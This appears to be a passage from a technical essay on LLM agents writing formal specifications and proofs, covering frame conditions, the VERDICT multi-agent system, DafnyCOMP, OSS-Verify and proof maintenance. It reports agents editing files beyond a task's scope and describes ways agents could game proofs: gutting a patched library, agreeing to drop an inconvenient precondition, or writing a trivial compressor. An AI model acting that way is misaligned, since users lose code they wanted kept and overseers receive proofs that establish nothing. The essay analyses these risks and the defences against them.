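Preguss's contracts passed 94% of their proof obligations, so a high proof rate can hide weak frame conditions. AutoFraming works out the frame by analysing the program and has the model write only the rest of the contract. It is designed to reject any revision that removes or weakens the frame. The 78 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 reached 77.

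In several cases, the model listed the right locations but left out the inputs that the new values depend on. These errors matter less because the lemma doesn't need those inputs. In a more serious case, the model declared that a function that writes two outputs changes nothing.

A verifier catches a frame that omits something the function writes. It accepts a frame that is too large, since a function that changes only one balance also meets a contract that allows it to change everything. An oversized frame creates more overlaps and therefore more work, but it doesn't make a false invariant pass. An agent can therefore write frame conditions fairly safely if a sound verifier checks them against the code. If the verifier cannot see a function's code, as with a library it has only in compiled form, it must assume the frame is correct.

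The 84 functions exclude those that need recursive definitions, such as functions on linked lists. Preguss wrote error-free frames for only 3.3% of the excluded functions. Fan and colleagues included such functions when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to write the specifications that VeriFast needs for 303 C functions. They classified 134 of the 303 as needing recursive definitions.

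Of 2,727 attempts, 31.4% passed the verifier. The best combination, Gemini with the most complete contracts as input, reached 44.2%. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors involved knowledge specific to this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules about memory, while general logical mistakes were rare. Better documentation and error messages might therefore help a lot, and newer models would probably do better.

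### Agents that change more than the task allows

A task also has a frame, which is the set of files and functions the user wants the agent to change. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* measured how often agents went beyond it, using about 7,400 tasks built from 115 Python repositories. When agents only had to complete a function, they modified unrelated files in at most 3.2% of cases. The rates were often higher for other tasks.

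| Agent and model | Unrelated files modified when deleting files or moving code | Unrelated files modified when running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.5% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2025, so the numbers may overstate the problem for current ones. The study's headline figure, that agents changed the user's input in 50.5% of cases, also sounds worse than it is. It comes from function-completion tasks, for which the researchers compared only the text describing the function, not its code. On the file tasks they compared whole functions, and Claude Code made unintended changes in 30% of cases.

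The same model behaved differently in different harnesses. The researchers traced many of the unwanted changes in OpenHands to a file tool that could still write during read-only tasks. They then tested written rules, alone and combined with specialised editing tools, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over all tasks, OpenHands modified unrelated files in 15.2% of cases, which fell to 10.7% with rules and 10.1% with the combination. In smolagents, the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.8% with rules and 1.7% with the combination.

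The researchers conclude that instructions are not enough without restrictions on tools. The smolagents results support this, but in OpenHands, adding specialised tools to the rules made almost no difference on this measure. OpenHands agents could still use the general file editor and shell commands, so the specialised tools didn't confine them. A limit on what an agent may change has to apply to every tool it can use to make changes.

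Even a strict limit on the files an agent may change cannot replace a frame condition on data. The edit that added `charge_fee` changed only one file, as the task required, but left the total wrong. Conversely, an agent that corrected spelling in the comments of fifty files would exceed almost any such limit without changing any data the program uses.

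## Compositional proof by many agents

Contracts and frame conditions divide a proof about a program into small proofs, one for each function. Different agents can write these proofs, and no agent has to read the whole program. The small proofs are checked separately and together form a proof about the whole program, called a compositional proof.

The rule for calls bases a function's proof on the contracts of the functions it calls, not their code. An agent can therefore verify a caller before anyone has verified the callee, as long as it records the contract it is assuming. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each part guarantees something assuming the other parts keep their own guarantees. It suits coding agents because each piece of work fits in a context window and many agents can work at once, but the agents' assumptions may be incompatible.

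### When separate proofs add up

Suppose `charge_fee` lowers a balance and then calls `record_fee`, a new function in `report`. One agent verifies `charge_fee` on the assumption that `record_fee` lowers the cached total by 5. Another agent verifies `record_fee`, which only adds a line to a list of fees, against a contract that requires nothing more. Both proofs succeed, but the total is wrong. The mistake shows up only when someone compares the contract the first agent assumed with the one the second agent proved. The proofs combine into a proof of the whole program only if each function's proved contract refines the contract its callers assumed.

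Even matching contracts can mislead when functions call each other in a circle:

```python
def f():
    return g()

def g():
    return f()
```

One agent can prove that `f` returns 5 by assuming that `g` returns 5, while another proves that `g` returns 5 by assuming that `f` does. Each agent's assumption matches what the other proved, but neither function ever returns anything.

A Hoare triple is still correct here, because it covers only calls that finish, and no call to `f` does. Circular assumptions are in fact harmless for triples, as an induction on nested calls shows:

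1. A call that makes no further calls meets its contract, because it never relies on another function.
2. Suppose every call with at most *n* levels of calls inside it meets its contract. A call with *n* + 1 levels relies only on calls with *n* levels or fewer, so it meets its contract too.

The induction doesn't cover calls whose nesting never ends. If a contract also requires the function to finish, its proof needs a quantity that gets smaller with each call in the circle and can't fall below zero. In Dafny, a `decreases` clause states this quantity. No such quantity exists for `f` and `g`, so the false proof fails.

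A similar condition applies to modules that run side by side and rely on each other. A module's guarantee about one step may depend on the others' guarantees about earlier steps, but not about the same or later steps.

### One agent for each function

VERDICT, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, applies assume-guarantee reasoning to C programs. It gives each function its own agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract. Otherwise the agents for two callers could rewrite the same contract in incompatible ways.

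1. Each agent reads its function and the functions that it calls directly. If a callee has no published contract yet, the agent assumes one based on the callee's code.
2. The agent writes a contract and any loop annotations, and runs a verifier called Frama-C on them.
3. The agent publishes the contract. The agents of all its callers receive it, which Lin and colleagues call a supply, and they recheck the proofs it affects.
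4. If a proof fails because a callee's contract is inadequate, the agent sends the callee's agent a demand for a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition.
5. The process ends when no agent has a supply or demand left to handle, or when the agents have used up their budgets of 24 rounds each.

The agents also had general tools for searching files, so VERDICT encourages a small view but doesn't enforce one.

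Lin and colleagues illustrate the process with the `swap` and `reverse` functions from earlier and a `main` function that calls `reverse`. In simplified notation, the finished contracts are:

```c
// swap requires:    a[i] and a[j] are writable
// swap ensures:     a[i] and a[j] have exchanged values
// swap may modify:  a[i], a[j]

// reverse requires:   n >= 0, and a[0] to a[n-1] are writable
// reverse ensures:    each a[k] holds the old a[n-1-k]
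// reverse may modify: a[0] to a[n-1]
void reverse(int *a, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n / 2; i++)
        swap(a, i, n - 1 - i);
}

int main() {
    int a[3] = {1, 2, 3};
    reverse(a, 3);
    // to prove: a is now 3, 2, 1
}
```

Three kinds of conflict can arise while the agents work out these contracts. Suppose the agent for `reverse` first publishes a postcondition that guarantees nothing. The agent for `main` then can't prove that the array ends up as 3, 2, 1, and no change to its own contract would help, so it demands the full postcondition from the agent for `reverse`. If that agent needs a stronger guarantee from `swap` to prove the postcondition, it sends its own demand to the agent for `swap`.

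A precondition can also be stricter than necessary. If `swap` requires *i* ≥ *j*, the call from `reverse` fails, because `reverse` passes *i* = 0 and *j* = 2 when there are three elements. The agent for `reverse` demands that the agent for `swap` drop the requirement. The agent for `swap` agrees if it can prove that the function works without it.

Sometimes the caller's precondition is too weak, as in the earlier example where `reverse` didn't require the writable memory that `swap` needs. The agent for `reverse` then publishes a stronger precondition, and the agent for `main` checks that its three-element array satisfies it.

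Resolving one conflict can create another. If an agent agrees to strengthen its function's postcondition, proving it may require a stronger precondition, which every caller must then prove. Two earlier tools, Preguss and SpecSyn, can't handle such a series of changes well because they work bottom-up. They settle each function's contract before starting on its callers, and can't revise it later if a caller needs a change.

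### Results on a certificate parser

The largest program that Lin and colleagues tested reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. It has 210 functions, 20,423 lines after preprocessing, and chains of calls up to 16 deep. Frama-C generates a run-time-error goal at each operation that could fail, such as a division or a memory access. Specification goals cover the contracts and loop annotations that the models wrote, including whether the callee's precondition is true at each call.

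| Tool | Run-time-error goals proved | Specification goals proved | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 |
| Preguss | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 |

These figures are averages over three runs with Claude Opus 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, VERDICT proved 99.7% of the run-time-error goals and 91.5% of the specification goals in 516 minutes. Experts had needed months to verify the parser by hand. VERDICT's model calls cost about three times as much as those of Preguss.

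The specification column is only a rough comparison because it scores each tool on specifications the tool wrote itself, and weak specifications are easier to prove. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to avoid weak ones. The tool alters the program so that it behaves differently, then checks whether the specification still verifies. If it does, the specification is too weak to rule out the altered program, and the model has to strengthen it. In the paper's own tests on open-source programs, SpecSyn proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, compared with 883 for OpenAI's Codex and 510 for Preguss. Its poor result on the certificate parser may be due more to the deep call chains than to the quality of its specifications.

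VERDICT's guarantee for a group of functions has two conditions. The agents must have proved all their goals, including the specification goals, and the group's entry functions must receive inputs that satisfy their preconditions. For a parser, the second condition might mean that the calling program passes a valid block of memory and its true length. An entry function is one that no other function in the group calls. Taken literally, this definition leaves no entry function in a group where every function has a caller inside the group, such as `f` and `g`, so somebody has to name the entry point.

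The full parser doesn't meet the first condition, because 9.4% of its specification goals remain unproved. Some run-time-error proofs may rely on an unproved contract, just as the proof of `charge_fee` relied on a false assumption about `record_fee`. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that VERDICT ruled out "nearly all" potential run-time errors. The largest program for which it proved every goal in every run had 1,635 lines. The partial proof of the full parser is still useful, because an expert could concentrate on the remaining goals.

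Lin and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without demands, the share of specification goals proved on two smaller pieces of the parser fell from 99.7% to 81% with Opus and 84% with Sonnet. Without assumed contracts, it stayed above 99%, but the agents had to send more demands (49 instead of 28 with Opus, and 48 instead of 11 with Sonnet). Neither change made much difference on four programs with short call chains. The researchers never removed supplies, because an agent that isn't told about a changed contract could keep relying on an outdated proof.

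Extra agents helped less when call chains were deep. On a 53-function piece of the parser, 32 parallel agents cut the time from 150 minutes to 21, a sevenfold speedup. The first round alone ran 19 times faster, but the agents then spent time reconciling the assumptions they had made.

VERDICT can't yet handle programs built on linked lists, trees or other recursive data structures, whose contracts need recursive definitions. The researchers left such programs out of their tests. This is a serious restriction because many real programs use these structures.

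### Writing every contract in one attempt

VERDICT's agents can revise a contract many times. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether models could write a set of matching contracts in a single attempt. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, originally contained 300 Dafny programs. Each program is a chain of two to five functions, each passing its output to the next. The researchers removed the functions' contracts and asked 13 models to write them again.

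With eight attempts at each program, the models wrote syntactically valid Dafny for about 96% of the programs on average, but the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote contracts that the verifier accepted for only 7% of the programs. The final version of the paper (Xu et al., 2026) adds 100 programs with more varied call structures and reports a best score of 2% on the chains. Models had verified more than 58% of programs on earlier benchmarks that tested one function at a time.

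The researchers classified 900 of the failures:

- In 39.2%, the contracts were too weak or inconsistent to fit together. For example, a function that adds up the digits of a number lacked the postcondition that its result is at least zero. The next function required a non-negative input, so the proof of the whole program failed.
- In 21.7%, the specifications or proof annotations contradicted the code or each other. One model inserted the assertion that 0 ≥ 1.
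- In 14.1%, an inductive argument broke down, often because a loop didn't preserve its invariant.
- The remaining 25% included syntax errors and proofs that ran out of time.

The digit-sum function has the same fault as the version of `reverse` that guaranteed nothing. Its specification doesn't say that the result is non-negative, which the function that uses the result requires. In VERDICT, that function would have obtained the guarantee through a demand, but in DafnyCOMP the one missing line makes the whole program fail.

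Xu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current model architectures can't reason compositionally, but the way they built their benchmark suggests that a lack of feedback may explain the failures instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate Python programs into verified Dafny and revise each one up to ten times using the verifier's error messages. This produced 564 verified programs from 1,200 attempts (47%). On the benchmark itself, the same model solved only 3.3% of the programs in eight attempts. The tasks differ, since a translator can choose how to write the code, but a gap this large suggests that feedback matters a great deal. However, the final version of the paper reports that the difficulty persists when models get more computation at test time.

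There seem to be no published DafnyCOMP scores for the newest models. Tan reports that the best score by a single model rose from about 68% to about 89% on DafnyBench, an older benchmark that asks for missing proof hints. However, DafnyBench doesn't test whether a model can write contracts that fit together.

### Proving functions in real systems

Models do much better when people have already written contracts that fit. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system and a storage system. In each task, the model must prove one function or lemma and may assume that everything else in the project meets its specification. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 797 of the tasks, or 94%.

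These specifications average 498 lines per task and cover much more than the absence of crashes. Some describe every step a distributed system can take. The model did almost as well on an operating system that was not yet public when the researchers began testing, so it can't simply have memorised the proofs.

Feedback was essential here as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 eventually proved 81% of the tasks, but its first attempt was correct on only 3%. Without a chance to revise, it would have looked nearly as weak as the models tested on DafnyCOMP.

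The results were worse when models had to break a proof into steps themselves. In 460 of the tasks, the human experts had used lemmas, which are smaller results proved separately. Opus 4.5 proved 92% of these tasks when it could see the lemma statements. Without them, it proved 87%, at an average cost of $52 per task. On the hardest project, a Kubernetes controller, it proved only 41% without them, at an average cost of $96.

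Proofs in the Kubernetes project often require strengthening an invariant until every operation preserves it. For example, to prove that a counter never equals 5, one can prove that it is always even. Yang and colleagues give this step as one reason Opus 4.5 failed even some tasks that included the lemmas, and global invariants often need it too. They also write that they have no evidence that models can turn a goal for a whole project into the right contracts for its functions. In their benchmark, people had written those contracts.

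### When a model does the checking

All the systems described so far use a verifier to check each proof, so a model's mistake normally makes the proof fail. Two looser designs also divide the program into functions, but their contracts are in ordinary language, and a language model checks the code against them.

FM-Agent, which Ding and colleagues used to find the `nullptr` bug, works from the top of the program down. A contract based on a function's own code tends to repeat the code's mistakes. When Claude Code wrote a contract from the faulty keyword function, it specified that words beginning with *n* are not keywords, so the function met the contract. FM-Agent instead has the model work out what the callers need and write the contract from that, the code and any documents about the system. The model then goes through the function block by block, works out what must be true after each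 one, and compares the result with the contract. If it suspects a bug, it has up to ten attempts to write a test that triggers the bug.

When a function has several callers, FM-Agent merges what they expect. If *n* callers expect the preconditions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ and the postconditions *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ, the basic idea is:

- precondition: *P*₁ ∨ … ∨ *P*ₙ, so the function accepts what any caller passes
- postcondition: *Q*₁ ∧ … ∧ *Q*ₙ, so the function delivers what every caller needs

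Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The postcondition can be too strong if applied literally. Suppose a function doubles a number. One caller passes 3 and needs a positive result, while another passes −3 and needs a negative one. No number is both positive and negative, so correct code would fail the merged contract. Under a sound rule, the function would have to satisfy *Q*₁ only when *P*₁ was true at the start, and likewise for the other callers. Ding and colleagues present the formula only as an illustration and leave the merging to the model.

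On the largest program, a C compiler, FM-Agent found 339 bugs. A simpler version found 57. It wrote contracts from the code alone and asked the model directly whether each function was correct. Because the two versions differed in both their contracts and their checking method, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Checking all four programs, 277,000 lines in total, took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens.

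Ding and colleagues acknowledge that FM-Agent can't ensure soundness, so it may pass incorrect code. In a preliminary test, the model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). If each step were that reliable and errors were independent, a 50-step argument would be error-free about half the time. The tests FM-Agent runs filter out false alarms, but they can't reveal a bug the model didn't flag.

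*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) describes NLForge, which works from the bottom up. For each function, a model writes a short summary of the memory it allocates, frees and initialises, and of what its callers must ensure. Checks of the callers then use the summary instead of the function's code. Using C programs from a verification competition, Li and Song compared this method with showing a model the whole program at once.

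| Model | Bugs missed, whole program | Bugs missed, summaries | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 6 | 267 | 307 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 218 | 97 | 106 | 277 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65 | 113 | 490 | 364 |

Summaries helped two models find more bugs but also led them to raise more false alarms, and had the opposite effect on Gemini. The benefit was clearest on a small group of tests with complicated control flow, many from real programs, where all three models missed fewer bugs. A wrong summary can also do more harm than an isolated mistake. If a function is wrongly summarized as never returning a null pointer, the checks of all its callers start from a false assumption.

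On a slightly larger set of tests, NLForge with Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 of 1,266 bugs but raised false alarms on 354 of 1,520 safe cases. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, gave no wrong answers but left 247 cases undecided. An overseer knows to investigate an undecided case, whereas a wrong "safe" from a model looks the same as a correct one. NLForge is therefore useful for finding bugs but can't replace a proof.

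### Invariants that agents could negotiate away

VERDICT has come close to proving the absence of run-time errors for a program of about 20,000 lines. There is less evidence on richer global invariants. VeruSAGE-Bench shows that models can prove most of the separate parts once people have written the invariants and contracts. But DafnyCOMP shows that older models could rarely write matching contracts without feedback.

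Run-time errors are an unusually convenient target because a verifier can derive what to prove from the code alone, generating a goal at every division and memory access. In a C version of the ledger, it would check that `charge_fee` uses a valid memory location and that the subtraction doesn't overflow. The faulty function would pass both checks, but no automatic rule would generate the goal that the balances add up to the total.

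Suppose someone has written that goal as the precondition of `print_report`, which prints the cached total. Another function, `month_end`, charges the fee and then calls `print_report`. VERDICT's agent for `month_end` can't prove the precondition, so it demands that `charge_fee` guarantee a matching total. The agent for `charge_fee` can't prove this either, because it is allowed to change the contract but not the code. It rejects the demand, and an unproved goal remains for an overseer to investigate.

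But the agent for `month_end` could also ask the agent for `print_report` to drop its precondition, just as the agent for `reverse` asked the agent for `swap` to drop *i* ≥ *j*. Printing a wrong total doesn't cause a run-time error, so the agent for `print_report` could prove that its function is safe without the precondition and agree to drop it. Every proof would then succeed, but none would establish the invariant. To prevent this, the people who set the invariant have to put it where the agents can't edit it.

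## Whole-program proofs and their upkeep as code changes

Agents that prove a program function by function can give up a contract that an invariant depends on. Another approach is to fix one theorem about the whole program in advance and let the agents choose everything that supports it. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification tools company, did this for 123 open-source libraries with a system called OSS-Verify and published the results in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

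### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many open-source projects already have small functions for this that pass a string of bytes to the library. But fuzzing can't rule out a crash, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits and a fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of them.

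OSS-Verify turns the fuzz test into the theorem that no input crashes the program. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how it works:

1. A compiler combines the library and the fuzz test into one executable for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. The system combines the executable with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
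3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The system then generates a new theorem for the patched executable, and the agent proves that one.

The agents did this for 239 fuzz tests. Each theorem covers every input under 64 MB, every response the modelled operating system can give and every memory layout. In all these cases, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or failed assertion. This guarantee is stronger than a Hoare triple, which holds even if the program loops forever.

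The agents also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). An agent could also make the theorem easy to prove by patching the library until it did almost nothing, so the developers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit.

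### Putting the ledger's invariant into the theorem

A ledger that prints the wrong total doesn't crash, so this theorem would normally miss the faulty fee function. But a failed assertion counts as a crash, and a fuzz test can contain assertions. Many existing ones do, for example to check that compressing and then decompressing some data gives back the original. A fuzz test for the ledger could treat each input byte as an operation and compare the totals after each one:

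```python
def fuzz_test(data):
    for byte in data:
        if byte < 128:
            transfer("first", "second", 1)
        else:
            charge_fee("first")
        assert sum(balances.values()) == report.cached_total
```

A single byte of 128 or more makes the assertion compare 95 with 100 and fail. The theorem is false, so no agent can prove it until somebody fixes `charge_fee`. After the fix, a proof would cover every sequence of up to about 64 million of these operations.

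Suppose an agent adds a `refund` function that raises a balance without updating the total. The fuzz test never calls `refund`, so the theorem is still true and its proof still succeeds. An invariant attached to the module would have applied to `refund` automatically, but the fuzz test covers the function only if someone adds a call to it.

Changes outside the library can cause similar problems. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data from a stream. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and OSS-Verify could prove that this never crashes. But the read function wrongly limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts with 24 bytes left and runs 16 bytes past the end.

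An application that reads once is safe. If an agent later edits it to read in chunks, which the library is meant to allow, the application reads memory it shouldn't. The library is unchanged and its proof is still valid, but the proof covered only one way of using the library.

Lim and colleagues propose broader tests that turn the input into any sequence of calls the library permits, so one proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have released such tests for 29 libraries as open challenges. The broader tests are harder to prove because the proof has to handle sequences of any length and data that persists between calls.

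### What the proofs cost

The classic example of a large verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Lim and colleagues report that it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The project ended up with more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C, according to Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the OSS-Verify proofs total about 180 million lines, an average of about 750,000 for each of the 239 theorems. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for an executable with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so these proofs are probably much longer than seL4's relative to the source code. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) puts the amount of Rocq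 that Claude wrote for the project at a billion lines, which may include failed attempts.

At Google's rate of about 20 tokens per line, writing 600,000 lines once takes 12 million tokens, or twelve context windows of 1 million tokens each. The agent therefore can't see its whole proof at once, just as it can't see all of a large codebase. This is less dangerous in a proof than in ordinary code, because Rocq rejects the proof if the agent contradicts something it established earlier.

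Nobody has to read all those lines either. Lim and colleagues list what people still have to trust: the fuzz test, the statement of the theorem, the models of the processor and operating system, the Rocq checker, and the computer it runs on. Work that once took experts years now takes mostly computation, although they say the number of tokens per proof still has to come down.

### What an edit invalidates

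A proof applies to the version of the program it was written for. How much of it remains valid after an edit depends mainly on whether the proof is divided along the program's module boundaries.

A modular proof of a function remains valid as long as the function's body and the contracts and definitions it relies on don't change. A tool can therefore store a fingerprint of these inputs with each successful proof and recheck a function only when its fingerprint changes, which is called incremental re-verification. VERDICT's agents similarly recheck callers after a contract changes.

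Take a function with 30 callers in a program of 20,000 functions.

| Edit | Proofs to redo |
|---|---|
| The body changes but the contract doesn't | 1 |
| The new contract refines the old one | 1, plus a proof of the refinement |
| The new contract doesn't refine the old one | 31, plus more if the callers' contracts also have to change |
| A module invariant changes, and 12 functions can break it | 12, plus the initial state and any proof that relied on the old invariant |

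In the second row, a tool that only compares fingerprints would recheck all 30 callers because the contract's text has changed. Proving the refinement once avoids that.

A monolithic proof treats the program as one object, so nothing similarly limits what an edit can disturb. The problem is worse for executables, because adding one instruction can move everything after it to a new address. The compiler may also keep values in different registers or copy a short function into its callers. Any proof step that mentions an old address or register is then out of date, even if the source code of the function it concerns is unchanged.

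Tasks in *SWE-CI* covered 71 commits on average. Writing a new 600,000-line proof after each commit would take about 43 million lines for a single fuzz test. A team could instead run ordinary tests on every commit and prove only released versions, but then an agent might build on a broken invariant for weeks before anyone noticed.

A theorem about a whole program can have a modular proof. In 2026, researchers proved that xv6, a small teaching operating system, maintains its invariants on a model of an eight-core RISC-V computer. They proved a specification for each kernel function, then combined these into a theorem about the whole machine. That structure should make it easier to see which parts of the proof an edit affects. OSS-Verify generates a new theorem for each patched executable, and how much of the old proof an agent can reuse depends on how it organised that proof. Lim and colleagues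 list reusing proofs across libraries that share code as future work.

### Proving only the difference

Sometimes it is easier to prove what an edit changed than to prove the whole theorem again. Let *S* be the set of inputs on which the new version may behave differently from the old one. If the old version never crashes, and someone proves that the two versions behave the same on every input outside *S*, the agent only has to prove that the new version never crashes on inputs in *S*. For example, if a patch's only change is to reject files above 16 MB, *S* contains only those files. This is why it was useful to reward OSS-Verify's agents for proving which inputs a patch affects.

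If *S* is empty, the old theorem carries over completely. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that this should help more as codebases grow, because many new features rearrange existing ones without changing what they do. The correctness of the new code would then follow easily from the old specification. The argument is convincing for refactoring and optimisation, which are supposed to preserve behaviour. It doesn't help with an edit like `charge_fee`, which is meant to do something no earlier operation did.

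The comparison also has to cover everything the invariant depends on. Two versions of the ledger could produce the same output on every input while one of them stored a wrong total that it had not yet printed. Matching outputs would be enough to carry over a theorem about crashes but not one about the total.

### Repairing a broken proof

When an edit invalidates a proof, the theorem may still be true. If it is, the agent has to repair the proof, and how it does so depends on the tool.

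Verifiers such as Dafny and Frama-C leave most of the proving to an automatic solver, which searches for a proof on each run. A small edit may not require rewriting any proofs, but the search can be fragile. A harmless change sometimes alters the search so that the solver runs out of time on something it proved before. Langley notes that frequent users develop a sense of what the solver will accept and write their code to suit it.

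In Rocq and Lean, another language for programs and proofs, a person or agent writes out the steps of a proof. A step that splits a proof into two cases, for example, fails if an edit adds a third. The usual repair is to run the checker, find the first step that fails, look at what remains to be proved there, revise the step, and repeat. The seL4 team also found it worthwhile to organise proofs so that they would need less adjustment when the code changed, a practice it called proof engineering.

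Langley suggests that language models may make this discipline less important. Once a theorem is stated correctly, it matters only that a proof exists, so an agent can replace an awkward proof with a new one. That seems right for a proof of fifty lines, but rewriting 600,000 lines after every edit takes a lot of work, much of which good structure can still save. Langley also points out that a complicated enough proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

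A proof repair can fail because the old steps don't fit the new code, because the proof needs a stronger invariant, or because the edit broke the program, in which case no proof exists. An overseer who sees only that the proof failed can't tell which of these happened. Langley describes spending hours on a proof before realising that the goal was false, and an agent can do the same.

It helps to let the agent prove that the goal is false. For the original fee function, the agent could submit balances of 60 and 40 and a total of 100, and a checker could instantly confirm that charging the fee breaks the invariant. The overseer would then know to fix the code rather than the proof.

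### A fixed target for an agent that optimises

A proved property can also stay the same while an agent rewrites the code under it. lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, has a theorem of this kind. For any data *d* of less than 1 gigabyte and any compression level *l*:

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

The theorem doesn't depend on how the compressor works, so an agent trying to make the compressor faster could replace the whole algorithm and would still have to prove the same statement.

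This type of compression saves space by replacing repeated text with an instruction to copy it from earlier. To compress "banana", a program can write the letters *b*, *a*, *n*, followed by an instruction to go back two letters and copy three. Copying one letter at a time gives *a*, *n*, *a*, which completes the word. Finding good repetitions takes much of the time, so it is a natural step to optimise.

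The proof can be split at the same place. One part proves that the decompressor rebuilds the original from any list of letters and copy instructions, as long as each instruction copies the text that belongs there. A second part shows that the search produces only such instructions. If the agent writes a faster search, it has to redo only the second part. The new search may miss repetitions or look for them in a different order, but every copy it proposes must match the data.

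A theorem like this would have ruled out the shortcut in Jitskit, where the database stored only a seed for each value. The proof would have had to cover every value a user might store, not just the ones the benchmark generated.

An agent could satisfy the lean-zip theorem with a compressor that copies its input without making it smaller. Such a compressor would be very fast, so the people setting the task still have to measure the size of the output.

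### Agents that write both code and proof

*VeruSAGE-Bench* tested models on proving code that people had already written and specified. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ongoing development, with agents writing the code and the proof together. It has 43 Lean projects adapted from real repositories, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. For example, one specification for a small bank requires a new account to have a balance of zero.

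Each specification applies to whatever implementation the agent supplies, so the agent can change the code but not the specification. To enforce this, the benchmark inserts only the agent's text from certain marked regions into a fresh copy of the project, then checks the proofs. It also rejects proofs that rest on assumptions the agent added. In VERDICT, by contrast, two agents could agree to drop an inconvenient precondition.

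The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, proving every specification in them. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, both in this mode and in an easier one that supplied the code. The unsolved projects mostly involved three kinds of specification: invariants that cross module boundaries, rules for keeping a protocol consistent, and specialised mathematics. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas.

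Letting agents change the code helped in some projects and hurt in others. Agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder projects, their rewrites broke existing proofs or stopped other parts of the repository from building. Agents cause the same kind of failure in ordinary repositories, but here the checker reports it immediately.

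Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed while the benchmark was being built. The same mechanism would help an agent repairing a proof after an edit to distinguish a false goal from a difficult one.

Vero gives each agent one fixed set of specifications, so it doesn't measure upkeep directly. A closer test would be a verified version of *SWE-CI*, in which requirements change over many rounds and researchers record how many proofs each edit breaks, how many the agent repairs and how much effort the repairs take. Agents had trouble with rewrites in Vero, which suggests they would find this difficult.

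### Outside the theorem

The OSS-Verify theorems concern particular RISC-V executables. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, in separately compiled executables. Fixing a bug in the source code helps them too, but the proofs don't formally cover their executables. Work on other platforms has started, and Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof covering a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

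OSS-Verify's model also omits dynamic linking, which most programs use to load shared libraries when they start, and it has only one thread. The stock counter that falls to −1 when two callers subtract at once would therefore pass. Machine-checked proof can handle concurrency, however. The proof of xv6 covers every way in which the eight cores' steps can interleave, as well as device interrupts and power loss.

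A formal model can also be inaccurate. The Anthropic project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard version. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They differed on roughly 850 programs, all of which involved already known edge cases. The proof alone would not have revealed these differences, because it compared the interpreter with the description, not with CPython itself.

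lean-zip shows where bugs can remain after a successful proof. A Claude agent spent a weekend trying to break it, with about 105 million fuzzing runs, and found no memory errors in the verified Lean code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on and that the proof assumes to be correct. It also found an input that could make the program stop responding to its users, in a part of the library for which nobody had written a specification.

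## Specifications that are missing, too weak or wrong

A verifier checks code against a written specification, so a faulty program can pass if the specification is incomplete or wrong. One input made lean-zip stop responding, and no proof could have revealed the fault because nobody had written a specification for that part of the library.

A specification can omit a global invariant, replace it with a weaker property that a faulty program also satisfies, or contain a rule that the program shouldn't follow.

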